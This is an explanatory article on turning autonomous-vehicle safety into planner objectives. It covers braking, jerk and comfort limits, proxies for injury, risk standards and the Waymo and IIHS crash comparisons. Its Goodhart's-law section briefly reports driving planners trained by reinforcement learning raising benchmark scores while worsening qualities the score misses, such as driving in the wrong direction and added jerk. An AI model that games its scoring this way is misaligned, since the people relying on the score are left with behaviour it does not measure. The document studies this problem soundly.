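# Defining safety as a programmable objective for autonomous vehicles: acceleration, lateral movement and passenger physiology as measures

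## What driving software has to be told about safety

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving, without a human driver, within stated conditions such as one city district or a motorway in dry weather. This definition is based on SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering vocabulary whose wording the EU's rules follow closely. The definition excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment.

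Within an ADS, the planner is the software that chooses the path and speed the car will follow over the next few seconds. Because it chooses by arithmetic, an engineer who wants the car to drive safely has to express safety as something the planner can calculate. The planner can't calculate injury to people, at least not when it is choosing, but it can calculate how hard the car would brake, how sharply it would swerve, or how close it would come to a cyclist. The engineer has to decide which of these quantities to use and how far to trust them as stand-ins for harm.

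### How a planner picks a trajectory

A planner produces a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) builds sixteen planners from textbook parts. In each, one component supplies the path, and another sets the car's speed and how far it departs from that path. In every cycle, the planners receive data on other road users, including six-second forecasts of their movement, along with the area the car can drive on, the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turn, and an instruction to go left, right or straight. They return six points half a second apart, covering three seconds of driving.

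Planners that run from sensor data to trajectory typically generate a set of candidates, score each one and return the best (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026, *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*). *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule-based planner that makes only 15 candidates, one for each combination of five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, and three positions across the lane. *Waypoints Matter* (2026) allows its generator up to 4,000. Planning has to be fast. The neural network in *DRIFT* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates 48 proposals and blends them into one plan in about 11 milliseconds. The whole model, including the processing of camera images, takes about 66 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, which is fast enough for about fifteen plans a second. The car drives only the first stretch of each plan before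 the next one replaces it.

The objective is the rule the software uses to rank trajectories. Engineers who write planners usually call it a cost function and minimize it. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, they call it a reward function and maximize it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat the two as the same idea with the sign reversed, in which a trajectory's score is the sum of the numbers assigned to its steps.

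A planner of this kind can fail in two ways. The candidates may not include a safe trajectory, in which case even a perfect scorer cannot produce a safe plan, as Xu and colleagues point out. Or the objective may rank an unsafe trajectory above a safe one.

### Speed, acceleration, g and jerk

Most of the quantities in an objective can be calculated from the timed points by subtraction. If two points half a second apart are 5 metres from each other, the car is doing 10 metres per second (m/s), or 36 km/h. If the next gap is 4 metres, the speed has dropped to 8 m/s. The car has lost 2 m/s in half a second, a deceleration of 4 m/s².

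Engineers often express such values in g, the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). A car that takes ten seconds to reach 100 km/h averages 0.28 g. One that stops from 50 km/h in seven seconds brakes at about 0.2 g, which is unhurried. The comfort threshold for braking in nuPlan, a benchmark that uses recorded traffic scenes to test driving planners in simulation, is 4.05 m/s², or 0.41 g. At that rate, a 70 kg passenger presses forward with a force equal to the weight of about 29 kg. Le Large and colleagues set their emergency stop at 8.0 m/s², roughly 0.8 g.

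Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, measured in m/s³. A driver who builds up to 4 m/s² of braking over one second produces a jerk of 4 m/s³, while one who stamps on the pedal and reaches the same braking in a fifth of a second produces 20 m/s³. Passengers also feel jerk at the end of a clumsy stop, when the braking force suddenly vanishes and their heads rock back.

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant deceleration a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a) metres.

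| Speed | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² | Braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 17 m | 9 m | 4 m |
| 50 km/h | 48 m | 24 m | 12 m |
| 100 km/h | 193 m | 96 m | 48 m |

Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. That distance excludes any delay before the brakes take effect, and half a second of delay at 50 km/h adds another 7 metres.

### Where a braking limit can go in the code

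Take the rule "do not brake harder than X", with X set at 4 m/s². An engineer can add it to the objective as a term:

`cost = cost + w * max(0, peak_braking(candidate) - X)`

Candidates that brake harder than X stay in the running, but each pays a penalty that grows with the excess, at a price w. The engineer can also make the rule a constraint, a limit that a trajectory may not break whatever it gains elsewhere:

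`if peak_braking(candidate) > X: discard(candidate)`

Or the engineer can leave the planner alone and write a monitor, a separate program that inspects the planner's choice and can override it:

`if peak_braking(chosen) > X: drive(fallback) else: drive(chosen)`

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, with no room to swerve. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 24 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. Braking at 5 m/s², it stops in just over 19 metres. With the penalty in place, the planner chooses the harder stop as long as the objective penalises hitting a person more than 1 m/s² of excess braking. With the constraint, the planner rejects the only trajectory that avoids the collision before scoring any. The monitor rejects that trajectory too, and the outcome then depends on the fallback. The constraint is therefore the worst form of the rule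 here, although it looks the strictest. Constraints suit rules with no worthwhile exceptions, and a braking limit needs an exception for avoiding collisions. Even the penalty carries some of this danger. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found two publications that penalise hard braking for comfort and warn that the penalty may conflict with safety.

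Real designs mix the forms and use each for different rules. Le Large and colleagues run two planners side by side and reject any proposal that would lead to a collision within the next two seconds that is the car's fault. They score the rest by multiplying several factors, including collisions over a longer horizon, staying on the road and driving in the right direction, so a zero for any of these makes the whole score zero. Braking and jerk affect the score only through a comfort term with a weight of 2, compared with 5 for progress and 7 for time to collision. If neither planner's proposal passes the collision check, the car makes the emergency stop at 8.0 m/s², which is not itself checked.

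On nuPlan, this arrangement reduced at-fault collisions to 16, from 25 with either planner alone. Part of the reduction may come from the stronger brake, since the test measured the brake and the check together. The check's accuracy is also limited by its forecast, which assumes that every other road user keeps its current speed and direction.

As a similar last resort, the software in *CoPlanner* (2025) orders emergency braking for one cycle when no candidate passes its first filter. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the driverless taxi operator Waymo, describes a layer on board the car, separate from the planner, that verifies the trajectories Waymo's generative model produces. Waymo (2026) says it keeps this check separate because engineers have trouble working out how a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands makes its decisions.

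### Why the planner needs a stand-in for harm

The planner must score every candidate trajectory within milliseconds, before anyone can know whether it would injure someone. Past driving gives little help with any single decision, because crashes are rare and nearly every choice a planner makes is followed by no incident. Knox and colleagues add that much of what makes a drive good or bad becomes known only at its end, which makes it hard to trace the result back to one action among thousands.

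Some researchers have tried to penalise the damage a collision does. Abouelazm and colleagues observe that this works in simulation, but that the damage is extremely difficult to calculate on a real road. They also found that neither ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics, nor its companion SOTIF, which covers hazards that arise without any fault, defines safety in a form that an objective could use.

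Engineers use proxy measures, quantities that software can compute in place of harm. Even a predicted collision is a proxy, because the software finds only that two rectangles overlap in a forecast, which may be wrong. The simplest proxies describe the car's own motion. Limits on braking and acceleration cap how abruptly the car changes speed, and a limit on jerk caps how quickly the acceleration itself changes. Lateral acceleration, at right angles to the direction of travel, measures how hard the car corners or swerves. A car can stay within all these limits and still hit a cyclist, so other measures track its position and motion relative to other road users. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users meet if neither changes speed or direction. It is four seconds for a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of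 formulas that researchers at the company Mobileye published in 2017, defines safe distances and how a car must respond when it no longer has them. A last group of measures uses pulse, skin conductance or pupil size to estimate physiological arousal, the passenger's stress response. Measures of injury itself, such as the change in a car's velocity during a crash, apply only when there is a crash.

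### Goodhart's law

If drivers who often brake hard also crash more because they follow too closely and look away, then a count of hard braking predicts crashes as long as it is only monitored. The count can become a less reliable predictor when software is told to keep it low, because the software can do so either by slowing earlier for hazards or by braking gently when it should brake hard.

This is a case of Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the law in its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measure that predicts harm while it is only observed may stop doing so once software optimises it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes four versions of the problem that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. The braking count belongs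 to their causal version, in which the measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, so changing the measure may not change the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also work out when the damage should be worst. They consider a true goal G, a measure M, and the discrepancy between them, ξ. A planner that searches for the highest M will find both trajectories that are really good (high G) and trajectories that M overestimates (high ξ). Which kind is more common among the highest scores depends on how often G and ξ take extreme values. If extreme values of ξ are rare compared with those of G, optimising M still helps. If they are common, further optimisation stops helping the goal and, in the strong form of the law, harms it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this strong result as a fall in the expected value of G as the threshold for M rises. For a planner, the most worrying errors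 are therefore large ones that the score cannot capture.

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, looked for such errors in the score of NAVSIM, a benchmark that some developers also use as a reward in training. The original score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. The researchers built 42 pairs of trajectories that were alike in everything the score counts, but one trajectory in each pair ran against the traffic, for 8.8 metres on average. The mean scores of the two groups differed by about 0.00002.

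That experiment proves a blind spot, and results from trained planners partly support the finding. After reinforcement learning, the smaller version of a planner named ReCogDrive raised its score from 0.863 to 0.905, but its mark for driving in the right direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both measures. Optimisation can therefore worsen a quality that isn't measured, but it doesn't always do so.

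A measure included in the score can also get worse if it is scored only on whether it stays under a limit. On nuPlan, Zhu and colleagues compared a planner named Plan-R1 before and after reinforcement learning. Its overall score rose, but its average peak of forward-and-backward jerk grew by 0.14 m/s³ when the surrounding traffic replayed a recording and by 0.21 m/s³ when it reacted to the car. The pass-or-fail comfort mark barely changed. The increases were small and occurred in simulation, but they show that this problem can arise in driving software.

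### A safe state and a safe way of driving

Engineers and regulators also use "safe" to describe how a car abandons a trip, which has little to do with ranking trajectories. SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition to which a user or an ADS may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has nearly the same definition and adds the term "minimal risk manoeuvre" for reaching that condition.

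Where the car has to stop is less clear. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in a European glossary, gives the examples of a motorway car with a minor sensor fault pulling onto the hard shoulder and a slow city shuttle with a damaged sensor stopping where it is. SAE International allows a stop in the current path of travel. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objects that this makes the term too easy to satisfy. If a car loses its sensors when it hits a deer and cannot tell whether the shoulder is clear, stopping in the live lane may be the best its software can then do, but a car with working software would have reached the shoulder. The post proposes separate names for the condition a system can attain and the condition people may expect of it. Without that distinction, any system that manages to stop counts as successful by definition.

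A United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the resulting texts, a draft UN regulation, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. Papers for these rules use the term "mitigated" risk condition. According to the summary that accompanies GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the proposed guidance lists stopping in lane among the possible end states. A submission from SAE, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), notes that the rules require no report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts with other traffic occur on the way.

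An inspector can verify that a car is safely stopped by looking at it at one moment, but safe driving depends on how often things go wrong over many trips. The European Commission accordingly defines unacceptable risk as a level higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The planner cannot test a single trajectory for this property. An engineer also cannot use the stopped state as the objective. A parked car has no braking, jerk or swerving, so an objective made only of limits on these would rank staying parked as highly as any trip. Le Large and colleagues guard against this with a progress factor, which lowers a candidate trajectory's score when it covers less than a fifth of the distance expected at the car's current speed.

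## Stating the harm that the measures stand for

An engineer who caps braking at 4 m/s² instead of 5 has made a judgement about injuries, even if it is unwritten. To check that judgement, a reader needs to know which injuries the car must avoid, who might suffer them and how many are tolerable. Researchers have graded and predicted crash injuries for decades, so the first of these is fairly settled, but the tolerable number is not. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that its cars are ready for the road, and *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports no generally effective way of setting the criteria.

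### How researchers grade an injury

Crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). A bruise is a 1, and a broken thigh bone is usually a 3. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), Waymo's account of how it argues that its cars are safe, lists energy dissipation, tissue damage, treatment, impairment and quality of life as the factors in a grade. Researchers usually grade a person with several injuries by the worst one.

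Police officers in the United States record injuries with a rougher code instead of this scale. The code's top two levels are death and "incapacitating" injury, and Waymo counts crashes at either level as "serious injury or worse". The federal reports that operators of automated cars must file use another set of grades, which Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) criticise in *Rise of the machines* for not matching the codes in other crash databases. A target such as "no more than one serious injury per ten million miles" is therefore unclear without a named scale.

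### How a collision turns into an injury

Delta-v is the change in a vehicle's velocity during a collision. It predicts injury well because the people inside have to go through the same change. When two vehicles collide and move off together, their masses determine how they share the closing speed v:

`delta-v of A = v * mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B)`

The lighter party takes the larger change. For a 2,000 kg car travelling at 50 km/h, ignoring braking and rebound, the formula gives these values:

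| What the car hits | Delta-v of the car | Delta-v of what it hits |
|---|---|---|
| A rigid wall | 50 km/h | 0 km/h |
| A stationary 20,000 kg lorry | 45 km/h | 5 km/h |
| A stationary 2,000 kg car | 25 km/h | 25 km/h |
| A 75 kg pedestrian | 2 km/h | 48 km/h |

The passengers of the car that hits the pedestrian slow by about 2 km/h, as they would in a quarter of a second of braking at 2 m/s². An objective that measured only the forces inside the car would barely register the collision. Crash statistics have the same problem. Waymo says that 41% of its reported crashes had a delta-v below 1 mph and that such crashes usually leave only dents and scratches. A car that hits a pedestrian at 40 km/h also has a delta-v below 1 mph, so Waymo leaves crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists out of that figure.

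To get from delta-v to injury, researchers fit a curve to records of real crashes. A common choice is the logistic curve:

`P(injury) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(a + b * delta_v)))`

The crash records determine a and b, and researchers often add terms for the type of collision, the person's age and whether they wore a seat belt. Each curve describes one grade of injury, such as AIS 3 or worse. It stays nearly flat at low speeds, climbs steeply and then levels off towards 100%. David Richards estimated in a 2010 report for the UK Department for Transport that a belted driver in a frontal crash has a 17% risk of death at a delta-v of 64 km/h and a 60% risk at 80 km/h. In a side impact, where there is much less car between the driver and the other vehicle, the risk is 85% at 64 km/h.

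For pedestrians, researchers use the car's speed at impact, since the pedestrian's delta-v is nearly the same. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety published these estimates in 2011:

| Risk to the pedestrian | Impact speed for severe injury (AIS 4 or worse) | Impact speed for death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 25% | 37 km/h | 51 km/h |
| 50% | 50 km/h | 68 km/h |
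| 75% | 63 km/h | 80 km/h |
| 90% | 74 km/h | 93 km/h |

Tefft found that a 70-year-old hit at 40 km/h faces about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 56 km/h. These estimates come from crashes in the United States in the 1990s, and cars have changed shape since, so the general form of the curve is more dependable than the exact speeds.

In the earlier example, a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. If the car does not brake, the pedestrian has roughly an even chance of a severe injury and nearly a one in four chance of dying. Braking at 4 m/s² lowers the impact speed to about 21 km/h, where the risk of severe injury is below 10%. A statement of harm that counts only collisions treats these two outcomes as equal. Waymo's simulated tests avoid this by assessing each conflict for serious injury as well as for collision, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo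 Automated Driving System* (2022).

### Safety as the absence of unreasonable risk

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury to people. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context under "valid societal moral concepts". Its companion standard, ISO 21448 (SOTIF), applies the same definition to cases such as a sensor with too short a range.

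The definition of safety depends on the word "unreasonable", and the standards do not attach a number to it. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, leaves the threshold to the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case therefore also decides what "safe" means. It also notes that ISO 26262 has no explicit requirement to add up the risks from unrelated hazards. A car could pass on each of a hundred hazards and still hurt too many people. UL 4600 strongly recommends calculating the total risk.

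Regulators have adopted the same definition. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds it in both the European Commission's 2022 regulation and UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. Both use the same human baseline, but only the EU regulation ties its criteria to the conditions in which the system operates.

To make the definition testable, an engineer needs an acceptance criterion, which states the tolerable risk, and a validation target, the result that would show the car meets that criterion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes several justifications that ISO 21448 allows for a criterion. A company can argue that the system reduces risk overall, that it is at least as good as comparable established systems, that it adds little to the risk of death people already face, or that reducing the risk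 further is not reasonably practicable. Each justification needs a benchmark, and most companies choose human drivers.

### Fewer injuries than human drivers

The best-known version of this benchmark comes from a German federal ethics commission, which wrote in 2017 that authorities should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. Its appeal is that replacing human drivers with cars that injure fewer people would reduce injuries.

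It is less clear how much better the cars should be. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite two answers. A 2017 report from the research organisation RAND popularised the view that a 10% improvement is enough, because every year of waiting for a better system means more deaths. A survey by Liu and colleagues found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

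Showing any improvement over human drivers takes a lot of driving. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in its cities have 0.21 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles. A fleet with no such crash would therefore need about 14 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it does better. Koopman and Widen give a US average of one death per 74 million miles, so showing the same for deaths would take about 220 million miles without one. After each software update, the earlier miles may no longer count as evidence.

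The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania differs about fivefold between the safest and the most dangerous type of road. The average for American drivers also reflects cars that are 12 years old on average, and some driving in snow or while drunk. A new car on dry city streets should have a lower death rate than that average, whether a human or a computer is driving.

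This makes it possible to credit automation with safety gains that come from something else. Suppose a company fits automatic emergency braking to a car, which cuts crashes by 30%, and then adds driving software that raises them by 20% from that lower level. The car now has 16% fewer crashes than the old fleet, but it would have 30% fewer with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

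### Why a better average may not be enough

Koopman and Widen accept a positive risk balance as necessary but deny that it is sufficient. One reason is that the benefits and harms may fall on different people. For example, in a city with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, automated cars could halve the total to 50 while doubling pedestrian deaths to 40. This would be a large improvement on average, but Koopman and Widen expect many people to reject it, especially since the pedestrians never chose to ride in the cars.

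Their other main reason is how courts treat negligence. If a driver runs a red light and kills someone, a court does not subtract the lives that driver saved on other days. They want software held to the same standard, with the manufacturer responsible. American regulators already work in a similar way, since they usually order recalls for a specific dangerous behaviour without asking whether the vehicle is safer overall.

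Koopman and Widen also do not want companies to excuse crashes by blaming other people. A robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason may get hit from behind twice as often as a human driver without ever being legally at fault. They therefore ask for two comparisons with human drivers, one for crashes that are the car's fault and one for all crashes.

Their alternative is to define safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which lower total risk is only one. Other constraints would limit the risk that vulnerable groups face, rule out negligent driving and require companies to follow industry standards. They also count indirect harm, such as when a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance.

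A drawback of this approach is that a constraint protecting one group can rule out the design with the fewest deaths. Koopman and Widen concede this when they propose that a car should never swerve into a bystander to save its passengers. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths will reject such a rule. The disagreement is partly moral, so better crash data cannot settle it. But much of the argument holds even if only totals matter, because a pattern of deaths among pedestrians, which an average can hide, often points to a defect that engineers could fix.

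### Waymo's criteria and its reply

Waymo's position is that companies need to consider both overall injury rates and acceptable behaviour in single events. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) calls the debate between the two a "false choice". *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) similarly separates "global" criteria, which use statistics from the whole operation, from "scenario-based" ones.

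Waymo's 2023 paper classifies criteria for driving behaviour by five properties: how severe the harm could be; whether the car starts a conflict or responds to one; whether the criterion tests obeying rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions; whether the system is working normally; and whether the criterion applies to single events or rates. The 2025 paper sets out twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a release.

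Several of these criteria deal directly with crashes. Waymo predicts collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with a human benchmark. It also simulates conflicts that other road users start and compares the car with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. Other criteria cover pedestrians and cyclists, rare situations with a high potential for injury, and traffic rules. Another limits improper stops and stranded cars. The rest cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, the severity of software bugs, the management of known risks and monitoring after release.

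So Waymo looks at most of what Koopman and Widen ask for, but it is less clear what would make a release fail. Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, and they write that no criterion formally takes priority over the others. The final step combines the results by judgement, because they consider a single total of all risks unachievable at present. A poor result for cyclists could block a release, but the published criteria do not require this. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Waymo treats its criteria as constraints in Koopman and Widen's sense or lets good results on some outweigh poor results on others.

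### What the crash record shows

The most careful outside comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In July 2026, Teoh and colleagues reported that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

The two counts were hard to compare because, until 2025, companies had to report almost any contact to the US road safety regulator, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 reports from several companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped cases that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or had a human driving the autonomous vehicle. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Including doubtful cases, 159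 met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a driver.

Those 64 crashes took place over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was about 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Both rates exclude motorways. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Seven Waymo crashes were of unknown severity, but the reduction is still about 75% if all crashes of unknown severity, for both Waymo and human drivers, are counted as injury crashes.

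The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. There were also few data on the people Koopman and Widen worry about most. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, which gives a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. The data therefore do not show whether cyclists were safer around Waymo's cars.

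Teoh and colleagues describe the judgement about police reports as subjective. Nearly half of the crashed Waymo cars were empty, which lowers the number of people who could get hurt. The results cover only Waymo, because no other company published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues also warn that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a deployment safe, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

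Waymo's own figures are more recent and cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. They count every crash in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault:

| Type of crash | Human benchmark over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
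| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

If these figures are right, risk has not shifted from passengers to people outside the car, at least in Waymo's five cities. The cyclist result is particularly useful because the IIHS sample was too small to give one. About half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, for which the reduction is only 48%.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the benchmark, which can matter more than the statistical margin of error. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report. Without that correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The benchmarks differ more for San Francisco, where Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS uses 1.27. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of this difference. Much of the rest probably comes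 from geography, since IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which is arguably fairer to its cars.

Deaths remain hard to assess because human drivers, at the US average rate, would cause fewer than four over 271 million miles, too few to reveal a moderate difference from Waymo's cars. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo says these results do not establish whether its cars are "safe enough", a question it leaves to its safety case.

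### What to write down before choosing a threshold

A statement of harm should settle the following points before anyone picks a limit for braking, swerving or distance:

- Whose injuries count. The list should include people outside the car, and it should say whether indirect harm counts, such as a blocked ambulance.
- Which injuries count, on a named scale, and whether collisions without injury count at all.
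- The unit. By Waymo's figures, the United States had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one. A company that compares one rate with the other can look nearly twice as good or as bad as it is.
- The human driver used for comparison: average or sober and attentive, in what age of car, on which roads and in what weather.
- The maximum tolerable rate for everyone together, with separate maximums for pedestrians, cyclists and any other group that might bear more of the risk.
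- Behaviour that no average can excuse, such as running a red light.
- Whether crashes that are legally someone else's fault count. An engineer who leaves them out gives the car no credit for defensive driving.
- How much evidence is enough, stated as a number of miles and a level of confidence, and how much of it carries over after a software update.
- Who approves these figures, and what would make them stop the cars.

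## Setting limits on braking and acceleration

Published limits on braking range from about 1 m/s² to 8 m/s² because they serve different purposes. A comfort limit is the hardest braking that passengers find acceptable. A limit for normal operation is the hardest braking that a driver or driving system uses in everyday traffic. The physical limit is the hardest braking that the tyres and brakes can deliver in the current road conditions. An engineer who uses a limit without checking its purpose may build a car that brakes too gently to stop for a pedestrian, or so hard that it throws its passengers forward at every junction.

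### What passengers accept

de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, put 23 university staff and students in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform. Each person sat with eyes closed through 136 short pushes forwards, backwards and sideways, with peak accelerations from 0.4 to 2 m/s², and gave each push a number for discomfort. Afterwards they matched their numbers to seven labels from "excellent" to "terrible", so that the researchers could compare people who had used different scales.

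The "good" range for forward pushes ended at 0.89 m/s². The "so-so" range, which the researchers treat as the edge of what is acceptable, ended at 1.23 m/s², and "terrible" began at 2.12 m/s². The thresholds for backward pushes were 0.10 m/s² lower. A braking car accelerates backward, so the limit for braking would be about 1.13 m/s².

A car that never braked harder than that would need 12 seconds and 85 metres to stop from 50 km/h. Most drivers are less gentle, and in urban driving that the same researchers recorded in The Hague, the hardest 1% of accelerations exceeded 2.2 m/s². Participants in their experiment were probably stricter than they would be on a real trip, because they couldn't see the pushes coming and some said the unpredictability was itself uncomfortable. The pushes lasted at most 2.5 seconds and never exceeded 2 m/s², so the boundary for "terrible" is extrapolated.

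Older studies of public transport reached similar figures. De Winkel and colleagues report that a 1976 survey by Hoberock put the acceptable range for steady, non-emergency braking and acceleration at 1.08 to 1.47 m/s². A Swedish rail study from 1984 found that walking passengers tolerated the least, followed by standing and then seated passengers. People on their feet can fall, so in a shuttle with standing passengers a comfort limit is partly a safety limit. Criticality Metrics' *Longitudinal Jerk (LongJ)* notes that analysts of trains and buses use jerk to assess whether standing passengers can react in time.

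The evidence on jerk is weaker. Hoberock thought that jerk above 2.94 m/s³ was unlikely to be acceptable, and *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adopts a limit of 0.9 m/s³ from an earlier study. But de Winkel and colleagues found that pushes with higher jerk were, on average, slightly more comfortable. At a given peak acceleration, higher jerk means a shorter push, and some participants said the short pushes ended too soon to bother them, while others disliked the stronger kick. The experiment tested jerk only up to 15 m/s³, so the researchers do not rule out that higher levels would make passengers less comfortable.

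Some of the disagreement about jerk may come from data processing. A 2017 study of everyday driving by Feng and colleagues put the 99th percentile of jerk at 2.6 m/s³, but only after averaging the acceleration over one second, which flattens short peaks. A planner that applies such a figure as a limit on unsmoothed jerk will reject driving that counted as ordinary in the original study.

### What cruise control may do

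Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed or keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead, while a human driver stays responsible. The first edition of the ACC standard ISO 15622 limited automatic braking to 3.0 m/s² (ISO, 2002), and the second edition raised this to 3.5 m/s² (ISO, 2010). Both editions limit acceleration to 2.0 m/s² and the rate at which braking builds up to 2.5 m/s³.

These limits assume that a driver is ready to brake harder. The 2010 edition describes ACC as a way to relieve the driver, applies to traffic without emergency braking, and does not require the system to react to stationary objects. An ADS has no driver to supply the extra braking, so an engineer cannot reuse 3.5 m/s² as its maximum deceleration.

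ISO 22179, a separate standard for systems that also work in congested traffic, required a car to be able to stop behind another that brakes at 2.5 m/s² from up to 36 km/h (ISO, 2009). According to de Winkel and colleagues, the standard's braking limit varied with speed between 3.5 and 5 m/s² and its jerk limit between 2.5 and 5 m/s³, and these values had no empirical basis. They report that the looser limits applied at the higher speed, but the code in batpilot's *hyundai longitudinal tuning*, a hobby project, applies the looser jerk limit only below 18 km/h. The code's version is more plausible, because a car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 18 km/h stops within a second and 2.5 metres.

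ISO (2018) merged the two standards, and a fourth edition of ISO 15622 is in draft, so engineers need to check the current text before relying on the older figures.

### What expert drivers do, and what tyres allow

nuPlan's limits of 4.05 m/s² for braking, 2.40 m/s² for acceleration and 4.13 m/s³ for jerk along the direction of travel come from recordings of expert drivers. Although nuPlan labels them "comfort", they describe how people drove rather than what their passengers felt. The braking threshold is nearly twice the acceleration at which "terrible" began in the Dutch experiment. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) uses a similar range, from 4 m/s² of braking to 2 m/s² of acceleration, because drivers who follow another car typically brake harder than they accelerate.

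The physical limit depends mainly on grip. Euro NCAP's *AEB C2C test protocol* (2019), from the European crash-test programme, expresses grip as a peak braking coefficient, which testers obtain from the maximum deceleration of a standard tyre on a dry surface. Multiplying the coefficient by g gives roughly the hardest possible braking. A coefficient of 0.9 allows 8.8 m/s², but 0.3, a plausible value for packed snow, allows only 2.9 m/s². On that snow, a planner programmed to assume 8 m/s² would calculate a stopping distance of 12 metres from 50 km/h, but the car would need 33.

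*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) lets its simulated car brake and accelerate at up to 8 m/s². That is close to the hardest a car can brake on a dry road, but accelerating at that rate would take it from rest to 100 km/h in 3.5 seconds, which few cars can manage.

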